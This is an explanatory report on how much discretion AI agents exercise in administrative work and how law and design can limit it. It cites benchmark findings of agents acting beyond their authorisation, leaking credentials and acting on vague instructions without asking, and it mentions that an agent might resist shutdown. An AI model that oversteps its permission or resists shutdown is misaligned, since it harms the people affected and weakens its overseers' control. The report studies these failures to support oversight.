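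The agents that skipped the records may have relied on an introductory file, which might be acceptable for a "short" summary. Most of the models were also small or old. Still, the agents clearly decided for themselves how much to read. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to look at the files and see what needed doing. It worked on one of the planted problems, such as an overdue review, in 87 percent of its runs, but in 35 percent it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

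A contradiction like that is much easier to find, by checking the file against the records, than an agent's choice of one defensible option over another. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Some agents had a short prompt stating a pro-immigration belief, and others had one stating the opposite. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and picked one to report.

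After the first round, the two groups had almost the same results. The gap grew as they tried different models, and again when they chose what to report. At one point, two agents had nearly identical negative estimates. One treated them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other blamed differences between countries and kept adjusting. Across this and three other questions, 86 percent of the 160 final reports passed a methodological review by another AI system. In a sample of 40 reports reviewed by human experts, 31 passed with a majority.

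*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found large differences between agents even when the quantity they had to estimate was fixed in advance. Agents encouraged to hunt for support for a hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than sceptical agents, depending on the dataset.

Both experiments deliberately steered the agents. They also involved research questions, which allow many defensible analyses, whereas the nurse's application has one correct answer. Anyone who checked both registers would see that a refusal was wrong. But an official who read only the agent's file would find one address outside the zone and a refusal that followed correctly from it.

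### Does the agent ask first?

However an agent does a task, it almost always has to choose between going ahead and checking with a person. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this choice with 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the agent is about to move a thumbnail image to the trash. Ten models had to say whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students labelled the same scenarios.

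Of these scenarios, 96 form 48 matched pairs that are meant to differ in only one respect:

- whether the user asked for the action
- how much is at stake
- whether anyone can undo the action
- whether other people will see the result.

In the paired version of the thumbnail case, the agent is about to delete the file permanently instead of moving it to the trash. A model that takes reversibility into account should be less likely to act.

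The models agreed with the students' majority label in 50.6 to 73.4 percent of scenarios. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule to show that a high agreement score can hide a failure to respond to details that matter. Under the rule, an agent asks for permission when one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and asks for information when one of 15 phrases signals a missing fact. The rule agreed with the students 69.1 percent of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded to the change in 22 to 34.

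The models' answers also predicted their behaviour poorly. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools and ran each five times. Every model asked permission less often when it had to act than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell least, from 19.2 to 15.8 percent.

The experiment doesn't show why. When the models acted, they could always ask a question, but they had to work out the action themselves, and the prompt never mentioned permission. Even so, a town that asked its agent whether it would check a conflicting address with the applicant would learn little about how often it actually does.

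The models did much better with explicit rules. For example, a policy might let the agent move a meeting without asking if only employees are attending and the slot isn't protected. The three models that Pochampally tested this way scored 97.3 to 100 percent, an average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six mistakes were unnecessary questions. So the low rate of asking occurs where the instruction leaves the agent to decide, and is not simply an inability to follow rules.

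The benchmark has several weaknesses. The scenarios are short and invented, and 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else. The students all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios and had no majority on seven.

Some of that disagreement may reflect discretion rather than careless labelling. In 12 scenarios, the user had asked for something narrower than the proposed action, such as a review of the calendar instead of a change to it. A majority of the students still favoured going ahead in eight of the 12, while the models mostly held back. If three people can't agree whether an instruction covers an action, the instruction probably leaves that question open, and whoever carries it out has to decide.

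### Going beyond the instruction

Strictly speaking, discretion covers only permissible choices, so an agent that breaks its instructions isn't exercising it. But when an instruction is vague, the agent has to decide how far its permission extends, and several tests from 2026 measured how often agents exceed it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a benchmark called AuthorizationBench, with 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their authority. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply that includes sensitive code.

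The researchers ran every task with 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents acted beyond their authority in 19.2 percent of runs, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent. The rate was almost the same, 19.1 percent, among the 6,327 runs that completed the task. A quality test that scored only completion would have passed all 1,209 of the completed runs in which agents overstepped.

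In matched tasks, agents overstepped about as often when it would cause direct harm (17.9 percent) as when it would not (20.8 percent). Agents that asked the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. This difference doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, since agents may ask mainly when a limit is easy to see.

The 19.2 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around known failures and added pressures that might lead an agent to misbehave. They also looked only for the forbidden actions they had listed for each task, so they could have missed others.

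In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine maintenance jobs on software systems, such as deleting old files or undoing a release. They kept the correct action the same and varied only the instruction. Agents changed the wrong thing or too much in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs, depending on the model and software. Among runs in which the agent acted, the range was 55.8 to 67.8 percent.

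Agents' accuracy fell most when the instruction didn't make clear which object to act on. When it named the exact object, 67.9 percent of the runs in which agents acted were fully correct. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", only 8.6 percent were. A parking office could create the same problem by telling its agent to renew "the Miller permit" when two Millers had applied. The agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake could do more damage, acting in 65.5 percent of low-impact runs and 64.0 percent of high-impact ones.

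The wording of an agent's instructions and the software around it can matter as much as the model. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a written statement of what the user had consented to raised the rate of unauthorised actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from zero to 17.1 percent. Agents running in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in at most 4.5 percent of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 percent in the three more permissive products.

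Most of this evidence comes from programming and office tasks. No existing evaluation accurately captures what agents can do in administrative work, according to separate research cited in the typology from Rystrøm and colleagues. The exact rates may not apply to a parking office, but agents there would probably still guess when an instruction is vague.

### A dilemma for the discretion test

If a system-based test counts path discretion, the parking agent needs oversight, but so does nearly every other agent, because choosing steps is what makes a system an agent. Even an agent that books meeting rooms would need oversight, since it chooses which calendar to open first. The test would still separate agents from fee calculators, but a legislature could do that more simply by naming agents in the statute. It would also need another way to decide which agents a person should watch.

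If instead only the final decision counted, the parking agent would need no oversight, because the rule settles who gets a permit. No one would look at the refusal before it went to the nurse.

Reserving the final decision for a person doesn't solve this. The benefits office might let a caseworker decide every hardship case and use an agent only to assemble the file. For the carer who owes 1,800 euros, the agent finds two ignored reminders and stops before it opens a letter from her father's doctor. The caseworker reads the file, sees no sign of illness and decides to collect the debt. Officially, only the caseworker exercised discretion, but the agent had left the main reason for leniency out of the file.

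An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that help patients obtain care, such as a new walker for someone with two public insurance plans. The agent must get the patient's permission before acting, and it must get each fact from someone who can confirm it. It can fail by not getting the walker, or by getting it through an invalid route. Checking only whether the walker arrived would miss the second failure. The parking agent could fail similarly by emailing the nurse's employer to confirm her address. She would get her permit, but her employer would learn about her application.

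A task-based test has the same problem when the legislature describes the task. Renewing a permit is rule-bound if the task is to apply the rule to known facts, but much less clearly so if it includes finding out where somebody lives.

### Counting only the steps that matter

A defender of the discretion test could reply that a step should count only if the rules leave it open and it can change someone's entitlement or act on the outside world. For the nurse's application, the reply gives these results:

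| Choice the agent makes | Could it change who gets a permit? | Does it act on the outside world? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to lay out the case notes | No | No | No |
| Which register to open first, if it always opens both | No | No | No |
| Whether to stop after the vehicle register | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which of two addresses to believe | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whether to email the nurse or her employer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

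This is an improvement because the meeting-room agent can open calendars in any order without oversight, but the parking agent needs oversight to refuse the nurse after one search.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* already recommends something like the part of the defender's version about the outside world. Federal departments should have a person confirm any action that changes a system's state, such as sending, approving, spending or updating records, unless the action has a demonstrably low impact and is trivial to reverse. The Canadian rule doesn't depend on whether the agent had a choice, so it could cover an email that a fixed rule required, which the defender's version would exempt.

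Actions on the outside world are usually fairly easy to identify. But in one of the Government of Canada's case studies, an agent was only supposed to draft replies to clients, and the ticketing system could mark a case as closed after certain replies, so some clients received incomplete service. Whether a step acts on the world can therefore depend on software that the agent's designers didn't write.

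Just reading a record can also be a problem. Qu and colleagues count unauthorised actions that change something or read from a sensitive location. In an example from *SNARE* (2026), a user asked only for a database to be moved to a new format, and all four agents leaked the credentials for a live system. Most people would object if the parking agent looked up the nurse's address in her medical records, even if it changed and sent nothing. A legislature could fix this by adding access to sensitive records to the list.

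An agent can also change an entitlement by leaving something out, which is harder to oversee. If it never opens the population register, there is no email or update for anyone to approve. The Government of Canada recommends read-only access by default where possible. This prevents many kinds of damage, but a read-only agent can still assemble a misleading file.

Nobody can reliably list these choices in advance either. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' analytical choices into fixed categories, about a third of 1,120 items didn't fit. In one example, a choice outside the categories changed the conclusion.

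The town could instead test whether the agent's path affects the results. Suppose it takes 1,000 old renewals and lets the agent choose how to process them. The town then runs them again, but makes the agent open every relevant record and ask the applicant about any conflict. If 30 results change, the agent's choice of path decided those 30 applications. Repeating the first run would not be enough, because an agent that always stopped at the vehicle register would give the same wrong answer every time.

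Suppose all 30 are among 50 applications with conflicting addresses. The agent still chooses the steps for the other 950, but those applicants get the same result on either path, so the choice doesn't matter to them. The town could leave those renewals to the agent and give the 50 to a clerk. Applying the discretion test to applications rather than agents would avoid treating every agent as discretionary.

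This works only if the agent notices the conflict, which requires opening both registers. The town would have to make that step compulsory, which would remove part of the agent's path discretion before it starts work.

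## Can an agent's discretion be limited in advance?

Making the parking agent open both registers is one limit on its discretion. The town could write down others before the agent starts:

- It must check the population register, the vehicle register and the fines database.
- If both addresses are the same and in the zone, and the applicant has no unpaid fines, it renews the permit.
- It sends every other application to a clerk and never refuses one itself.
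- It may email the applicant but nobody else.

The nurse's application would then go to a clerk. The agent could still choose which register to open first, but that choice couldn't affect who gets a permit. The main reply to the problem agents pose for a discretion test is to let the agent choose its steps within fixed limits and have a person take over when it reaches them.

According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 paper on agents, checking every step would be worse than setting explicit limits, because it can cancel out the benefit of delegating and because people who confirm many actions may start to approve them without thinking. Explicit limits also suit current models, since the ones Pochampally tested followed written rules almost perfectly.

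### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the set of actions an agent may take alone its delegation envelope. An action belongs to the set only if it meets four conditions:

1. It fits what the user asked for.
2. It rests on permitted, current evidence.
3. It follows a permitted method.
4. The agent has the authority to take it.

The agent acts on matters inside the envelope and must ask about those at its edge. It must either pass matters outside the envelope to someone with authority or do nothing.

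Their example is an agent rebooking a business trip because a meeting has moved. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the new fare is at most $200 higher. It must use airline data less than 15 minutes old. It may hold a fare and draft a notification, but it needs approval to change an international trip. It should also ask about a fare increase close to the cap. The formal definition doesn't specify how close, so the company would have to choose a threshold, such as $180.

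The evidence condition addresses much of the problem in the nurse's case. A refusal based on the vehicle register alone would fall outside the envelope because the agent had skipped a required source.

Actions that are each permitted can be forbidden in combination. A company might let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. Armesto and Kolb therefore add conditions on whole sequences of actions, including their order and combined risk. *Sapien* (2026) describes software that enforces such conditions by checking, before each action, whether the agent's past actions plus the new one could be the start of a permitted sequence.

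### A purchasing agent with two thresholds

Often nobody can be certain that an action meets all four conditions. In a second version of the envelope, the agent may act alone if the probability that all four hold is high enough, and the required probability never falls as the action becomes more serious:

- act alone if P(all four conditions hold) ≥ threshold(severity)

Armesto and Kolb leave the threshold open, but comparing expected losses gives one. Let *c* be the loss from having a person check an action and *L* the loss from a wrong action. Acting alone makes sense when (1 − *P*) × *L* is at most *c*, so the threshold for *P* is 1 − *c*/*L*.

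Suppose the town also has a purchasing agent, and a check by a person costs 60 euros.

| Purchase | Loss if wrong | Threshold | Probability that all four conditions hold | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer toner | 600 euros | 90% | 93% | Buys it |
| Parking ticket machine | 6,000 euros | 99% | 97% | Asks first |

The agent asks about the purchase it has more reason to be sure of, because a mistake there would cost ten times as much. The 99 percent threshold is also stricter than it looks. If each of the four conditions is 98 percent likely to hold, independently of the others, all four hold only 92 percent of the time, which is enough for the agent to buy the toner without asking but not the machine.

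The agent could also place ten toner orders in a day. Each would stay within the threshold for a single order, but together they would put as much money at risk as the machine. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, holds that whoever authorises an agent should consider the agent's total exposure as well as its individual actions.

An agent's own confidence can be a poor source for these probabilities. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, studied a small open model on simulated tasks. Before training, the model's stated confidence predicted success hardly better than chance. In one of the environments, training cut the average gap between confidence and actual success from 42 percentage points to less than 12. But even a ten-point gap would make a 90 percent threshold hard to distinguish from a 99 percent one. Larger models may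 do better, but Hathidara tested predictions of whether the agent would complete the task, and an agent can complete a purchase that no one authorised.

Armesto and Kolb present the envelope as a research proposal and report no experiments. Both are executives at a company that develops related systems.

### Letting the model propose and the rules decide

If the envelope exists only in the agent's prompt, the agent has to enforce it against itself. A separate program can do this instead. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, call one such design "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". In their example, an agent has to tell an applicant named Nora which documents a master's programme requires:

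1. The model sees the goal and three possible actions: look up the requirements, send Nora an admission offer, or finish by answering her.
2. It proposes one action.
3. A program checks the proposal against hand-written rules, which allow looking up and finishing but not sending an offer.
4. The program carries out a permitted look-up and returns the result. If it refuses a proposal, it returns the reason and the model proposes again.
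5. The task counts as complete only if a look-up has succeeded, and the program stops the agent after four steps.

The model cannot send an offer, however good its reasons seem, but it still decides which permitted action to propose and what to tell Nora. The rules confirm that a look-up succeeded, but they don't compare the answer Nora receives with what the look-up found. Handschuh and colleagues say that the design limits what can happen but leaves open whether a permitted proposal is the best one. They have no measurements that isolate the design's effect.

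A stricter design has been tested, in which rules choose every step and the model only phrases questions and interprets answers. In simulated intake interviews of up to 96 questions, the combined system decided all 770 cases correctly. In 60 of the longest interviews, a model that applied the same rules by itself was right in only 31.

The results were less favourable at first in a simulated telephone triage service, where the model alone was right in 274 of 280 calls and the combined system in 243. The rules left a model to judge only whether the caller had answered the question, and that judgment caused the errors. After the researchers corrected it, the combined system was right in 278 calls. Fixing the path had left some latitude, but only in one place, where the researchers could find the fault.

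A checking program also needs reliable facts. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a checker that uses only what tools return and what users write, never the agent's own claims. For the parking agent, such a checker would look for results from both registers instead of accepting the agent's claim that it had consulted them.

However, the checker can't make up for a bad rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that enforcement cannot recover a condition the written policy omits. If the town's rule left out the fines database, the checker would approve renewals for people with unpaid fines every time. Robodebt's software similarly applied a flawed formula exactly as written.

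### Levels of authority

Some researchers want developers to settle an agent's authority before they build it. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, sort actions into three tiers. For a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge, the tiers might be:

- **Autonomous:** read the patient's chart and compare medication lists.
- **Advisory:** draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve.
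- **Prohibited:** sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient or change standing medication orders.

The developers first have to show that they need an agent at all. For example, they might commit in advance to cutting discharge delays by at least 20 percent over 90 cases. In a second example, Arora and colleagues reject an agent for code review because the task is predictable enough for a simpler system. Much of the parking office's work might not need an agent either. An ordinary program could renew the permits of people whose addresses match, and it would have no path discretion to limit.

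In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent's authority changes over time, separately for each skill. The agent moves up a level only when there is evidence that it is competent and a person has recorded their approval, and it moves down automatically if its work gets worse. The parking agent might earn the right to renew permits alone while still needing approval for its emails to applicants.

In the advisory tier, as with the agent that assembled the carer's file, whoever approves a draft may never see what the agent left out. *AI-GRACE* notes that recommendations can have serious effects even when the agent executes nothing. Rules about which documents the agent must read should therefore apply to drafts as well as to final actions. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners but have not yet tested their approach on real systems.

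### What the law does with human agents

People relied on brokers, employees and other agents long before software, and they rarely listed every permitted act. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines how the law handles the discretion this leaves. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which site to use, what to sell or how to advertise, so the agent must decide.

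Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a human agent in this position must interpret the instructions reasonably, infer what the principal (the person who gave them) wants, and sometimes ask. A general duty of loyalty covers much of what the instructions leave out, so the principal does not have to prohibit every way the agent might abuse the power.

Kolt argues that the usual means of making human agents behave may work less well on AI agents:

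- **Incentives.** A commission motivates a salesperson, but an AI agent doesn't necessarily care about money. Its failures also often come from incompetence instead of disloyalty. Giving it financial interests of its own could create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent.
- **Monitoring.** Agents may act too fast, too often and too unpredictably for people to follow. Other AI systems could watch them, but they would be open to the same kinds of failure.
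- **Enforcement.** Fines and prison do not deter software. Shutting an agent down may be expensive if a business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist.

The threat of a fine can still make the town or its supplier careful, which weakens the point about fines. But they would have to act on that threat before the agent ran, by testing it and restricting what it can do, so Kolt's argument gives them a reason to set limits in advance.

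An envelope is hard to specify because somebody has to try to foresee every situation, and agency law uses broad duties partly because nobody can. Emergency controls face the same difficulty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an automatic shutdown needs a trigger specified beforehand, and that undoing an agent's actions requires a safe state to return to. The town can cancel a wrongly issued permit, but an email can't be undone once the nurse's employer has read it.

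Kolt suggests training agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more often. That would help with gaps in the envelope if the agent noticed them.

### What Canada asks of departments

The Government of Canada's guide tells federal departments to consider agents only when they have defined the intended outcomes, made the decision boundaries explicit and designated who is accountable. They must also be able to test and manage the risks. Besides its advice on read-only access and human confirmation, the guide asks departments to

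- label each agent with its level of permission, such as "draft only", and show users a short list of what it can and cannot do
- log its actions in a system that it cannot alter
- keep a switch outside the agent that can stop it
- name an owner, and pause the agent if the owner leaves and nobody takes over
- plan for tired reviewers, and occasionally have experts do the agent's work by hand for comparison.

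The guide returns to the agent that closed clients' cases when it should only have drafted replies. In the guide's better version of the example, the department gives the agent a short list of permitted actions. If the agent triggers a closure anyway, it pauses automatically and alerts the staff, who can reopen the case in one step. The department only needs to know that closing cases is outside the agent's job, and doesn't have to foresee why the agent might close one.

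Some of the guide's limits are less clear. Whether an action is exempt from human confirmation depends on what counts as low-impact and easy to reverse. The parking office might see a wrong refusal as trivial to reverse, but the nurse had already paid a 40-euro fine.

### Who applies the boundary's own terms?

Critics can object that written limits only move discretion, because an instruction to ask about "material" differences or make "reasonable" enquiries needs as much judgment as an instruction without limits. Legislators often choose such words on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that terms like "reasonable" and "fair" delegate discretion to the courts, and argues that nobody can break them down into well-defined factors. Armesto and Kolb partly accept the objection, saying that their method relocates ambiguity rather than eliminating it.

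Whether this matters depends on who applies the term. If the town's rule sends every conflict to a clerk, the clerk, who has the authority to do so, decides where the applicant "really" lives. The town can also define the term beforehand, by saying that a difference is material if the street, house number or postcode differs. Similarly, Finland allows software to complete a decision after an official has settled the part of the case that needs consideration.

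Vague terms are also fairly harmless if they can only add oversight. The town could keep its fixed rule and let the agent send the clerk anything else that looks odd. Handschuh and colleagues include a design like this, in which the model's verdict can make the result stricter but never looser. An overcautious agent would waste the clerk's time, but it couldn't exempt itself from the reviews the rule requires.

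The limits fail when the agent interprets the term that determines whether anyone checks its work. Suppose that, besides the 50 applications in 1,000 with conflicting addresses, another 30 have only spelling differences between the registers. A rule that sends every mismatch to the clerk produces 80 files. If the agent instead sends only the differences it judges "material", it might pass on 44 of the real conflicts and six of the spelling differences. The clerk has 30 fewer files to read, but the agent has decided six real conflicts alone, without anyone knowing which ones.

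A second model could decide what is material. *Sapien*, for example, lets policy writers state a condition in ordinary language and has a language model judge whether it holds. The second model then has the discretion, and different models may use it differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) asked five open models whether chatbot answers complied with 56 rules adapted from the published principles for Anthropic's Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases.

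Many of those rules were much vaguer than a sensible purchasing limit. One required an answer to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit". He and colleagues also found that rewriting the rules, or telling every model to use the same method of interpretation, could reduce disagreement. Five models can still agree on a bad reading, however. Courts can correct one on appeal, but He and colleagues found no comparable safeguard in AI training.

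A second model is still much easier to test than an agent because it answers one narrow question. The town can give it 500 pairs of addresses and compare its answers with a clerk's, instead of judging every path an agent might take. A system-based discretion test should also cover the second model, because its answers determine which applications a person sees.

This works for parking permits because the rule determines who qualifies, and the agent's discretion is mostly over how it finds the facts. It works much less well for the hardship letters. The benefits office could list the documents an agent must read and forbid it to contact a claimant's family. But if the agent may write off only debts that would cause "serious hardship", it has as much discretion over the carer's 1,800 euros as it would without that limit.

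## Can operators avoid the test by adding a human or by classifying their own systems?

Suppose the law requires a caseworker to decide every hardship letter. The benefits office receives 1,000 letters a week, and reading one properly takes fifteen minutes, so the caseworkers need 250 hours a week. If they just glance at the letter reader's recommendation and click "approve", each letter takes 30 seconds and the whole week's letters take a little over eight hours. The files look the same either way. The office could save even those eight hours by classifying the letter reader as a routine tool, or by dividing its work into steps that nobody would call judgment.

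### When a person only signs

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

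Article 22 doesn't mention discretion, and it could apply to the fee calculator as well as the letter reader. The absence of a person triggers it, so an office whose caseworkers click "approve" can argue that a person took part and that the article doesn't apply.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a related argument from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that its business partners made the actual decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

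The referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is low. The CJEU held that a score with such a "determining role" is itself an automated decision, so SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions in Article 22. If scoring counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would escape Article 22, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

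Under the judgment, the test depends on what happens in practice instead of who formally decides, but the judgment doesn't define how much influence is enough. High agreement between caseworkers and the letter reader would not show how much the recommendation influenced them, because the caseworkers might agree after reading the letter carefully. One would need to know whether they would have decided differently given a different recommendation.

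The office could test this on 100 old letters from the open group in its audit, where a tribunal would uphold either answer. One group of caseworkers sees a recommendation to write off each debt, and another group sees a recommendation to collect it. Suppose the first group writes off 85 debts and the second writes off 20. The recommendation has changed the result for roughly 65 letters, so the model is making most of the choices, even if a caseworker signs each one. If the figures were 54 and 49, the caseworkers would mostly be deciding for themselves.

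### A duty to ask about the machine

Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, sets safeguards for solely automated decisions. Samiul Huq points out that these don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. A claimant may therefore have fewer specific rights when a caseworker who usually follows the machine decides on their letter than when the machine decides alone.

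Huq argues that ordinary public law can fill part of this gap. In the 1970s *Tameside* case, a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education minister ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace them. The minister doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. But he hadn't found out whether the council could manage without them. Lord Diplock concluded that the minister had not adequately informed himself before deciding.

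Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation must likewise make reasonable inquiries into the facts of the case and into whether the system is suitable and reliable. How extensive those inquiries must be depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. Courts have also said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. So a caseworker deciding what counts as "serious hardship" might need to know whether anyone had tested the letter reader on letters from carers.

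The duty is fairly weak, though. Authorities mostly decide for themselves what inquiries to make, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought those inquiries sufficient. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig questions whether that standard is enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because information about reliability can become central to a rational decision when an authority relies heavily on a system. The duty also has to be enforced by somebody bringing a case, and few people would go to court over a debt of 1,800 euros.

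### Do reviewers use their discretion?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining the term precisely. Ten of the fourteen that emphasise discretion concern controversial American tools that score criminal defendants or families. The tools' developers and users point to human discretion as a safeguard.

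The evidence Green collected gives little support to that confidence. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. People often don't notice that an algorithm has changed how they decide. A caseworker could read the whole letter, believe the decision was independent, and still give more weight to the missed reminders because the letter reader had listed them first.

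Other reviewers override the system's recommendations and make the results worse. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green counts this as a failure of oversight, which it is if oversight is supposed to improve results. But on the argument from authority, these judges did what the law assumes, because they used their own judgment. Their record is a reason to doubt that discretion improves decisions, not, like the evidence about the London police, that reviewers exercise it at all.

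The results are mixed. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Green's evidence also predates most use of language models, and a caseworker may react differently to a written recommendation than to a number.

More recent work hasn't removed the concern. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. That is a share of errors, not scans, so it doesn't show how often clinicians accepted bad advice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* concludes that overseers can miss errors, fail to intervene effectively and introduce biases of their own. It is most critical of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

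The EU's AI Act names automation bias, but it only requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this misses causes within the organisation that uses the system. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop the office from giving each caseworker 300 letters a day. They add that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody can identify the correct decision, as is usual in discretionary work. Showing caseworkers opposite recommendations avoids this problem because it measures influence without anyone needing to know the correct decision.

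Some popular remedies for automation bias have done poorly. In the studies Green reviewed, the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. A better-supported method is to have reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. This would take the benefits office the full fifteen minutes per letter, but the office could spend 25 hours a week doing it for a random tenth of the letters and compare the results with the rest. Reviewers also need enough time, the authority to overrule the system and enough understanding to recognise when they should.

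Under some official guidance, a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the machine is a sign that the decision is really automated. A low rate of disagreement is a reasonable warning sign, but a required rate would be a poor target, since caseworkers could meet it by overturning every twentieth recommendation at random. Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The agency would publish its justification, and it could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed the plan and a democratic process had approved it.

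Without such evidence, a reviewer's formal discretion can help justify a doubtful system. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no use if it may never change a sentence, and that it needs to be good enough for that purpose if it does.

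### Who decides whether the rule applies?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit and a public summary of the results for hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer whose recruiters see a score for every applicant may decide that the score doesn't "substantially" assist them, and so publish nothing. An outsider who finds no audit on the employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is breaking it.

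The AI Act leaves less to the operator. It lists uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential public benefits, and treats systems intended for those uses as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system can still escape if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. The system must do at least one of the following:

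- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

An exempt system is not subject to the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The provider makes the first assessment of whether its system is exempt, but a system that profiles people never qualifies.

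"Narrow procedural task" sounds much like a rule-bound task, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret it in a similar way. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is procedural, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" involves a value judgment. General information about the law can be preparatory, but a specific recommendation on a case can't be. Applied to the benefits office, the draft would probably give these results:

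| System | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filing scanned letters in fixed folders | Yes | It sorts letters without evaluating them |
| Flagging forms with missing answers | Yes | It checks whether a form is complete |
| Ranking letters by how persuasive they are | No | It makes a value judgment |
| Fraud score | No | It profiles claimants |
| Letter reader | No | It recommends a result in each case |

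A caseworker's signature would not change the last row. The European Commission says that human involvement cannot take a system out of a listed use and can only help show that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished human work. So adding a person might put a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it would not put the software outside the AI Act. The Act does leave a gap, because it covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A hand-coded formula like Robodebt's would probably not count as AI.

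Providers still classify their own systems, but the draft requires them to document their reasons and register exempt systems in an EU database. Authorities can demand the assessment, correct the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The European Commission explains in the general part of the draft that a supplier cannot avoid the rules through a clause in its terms of service if its advertising promotes high-risk uses.

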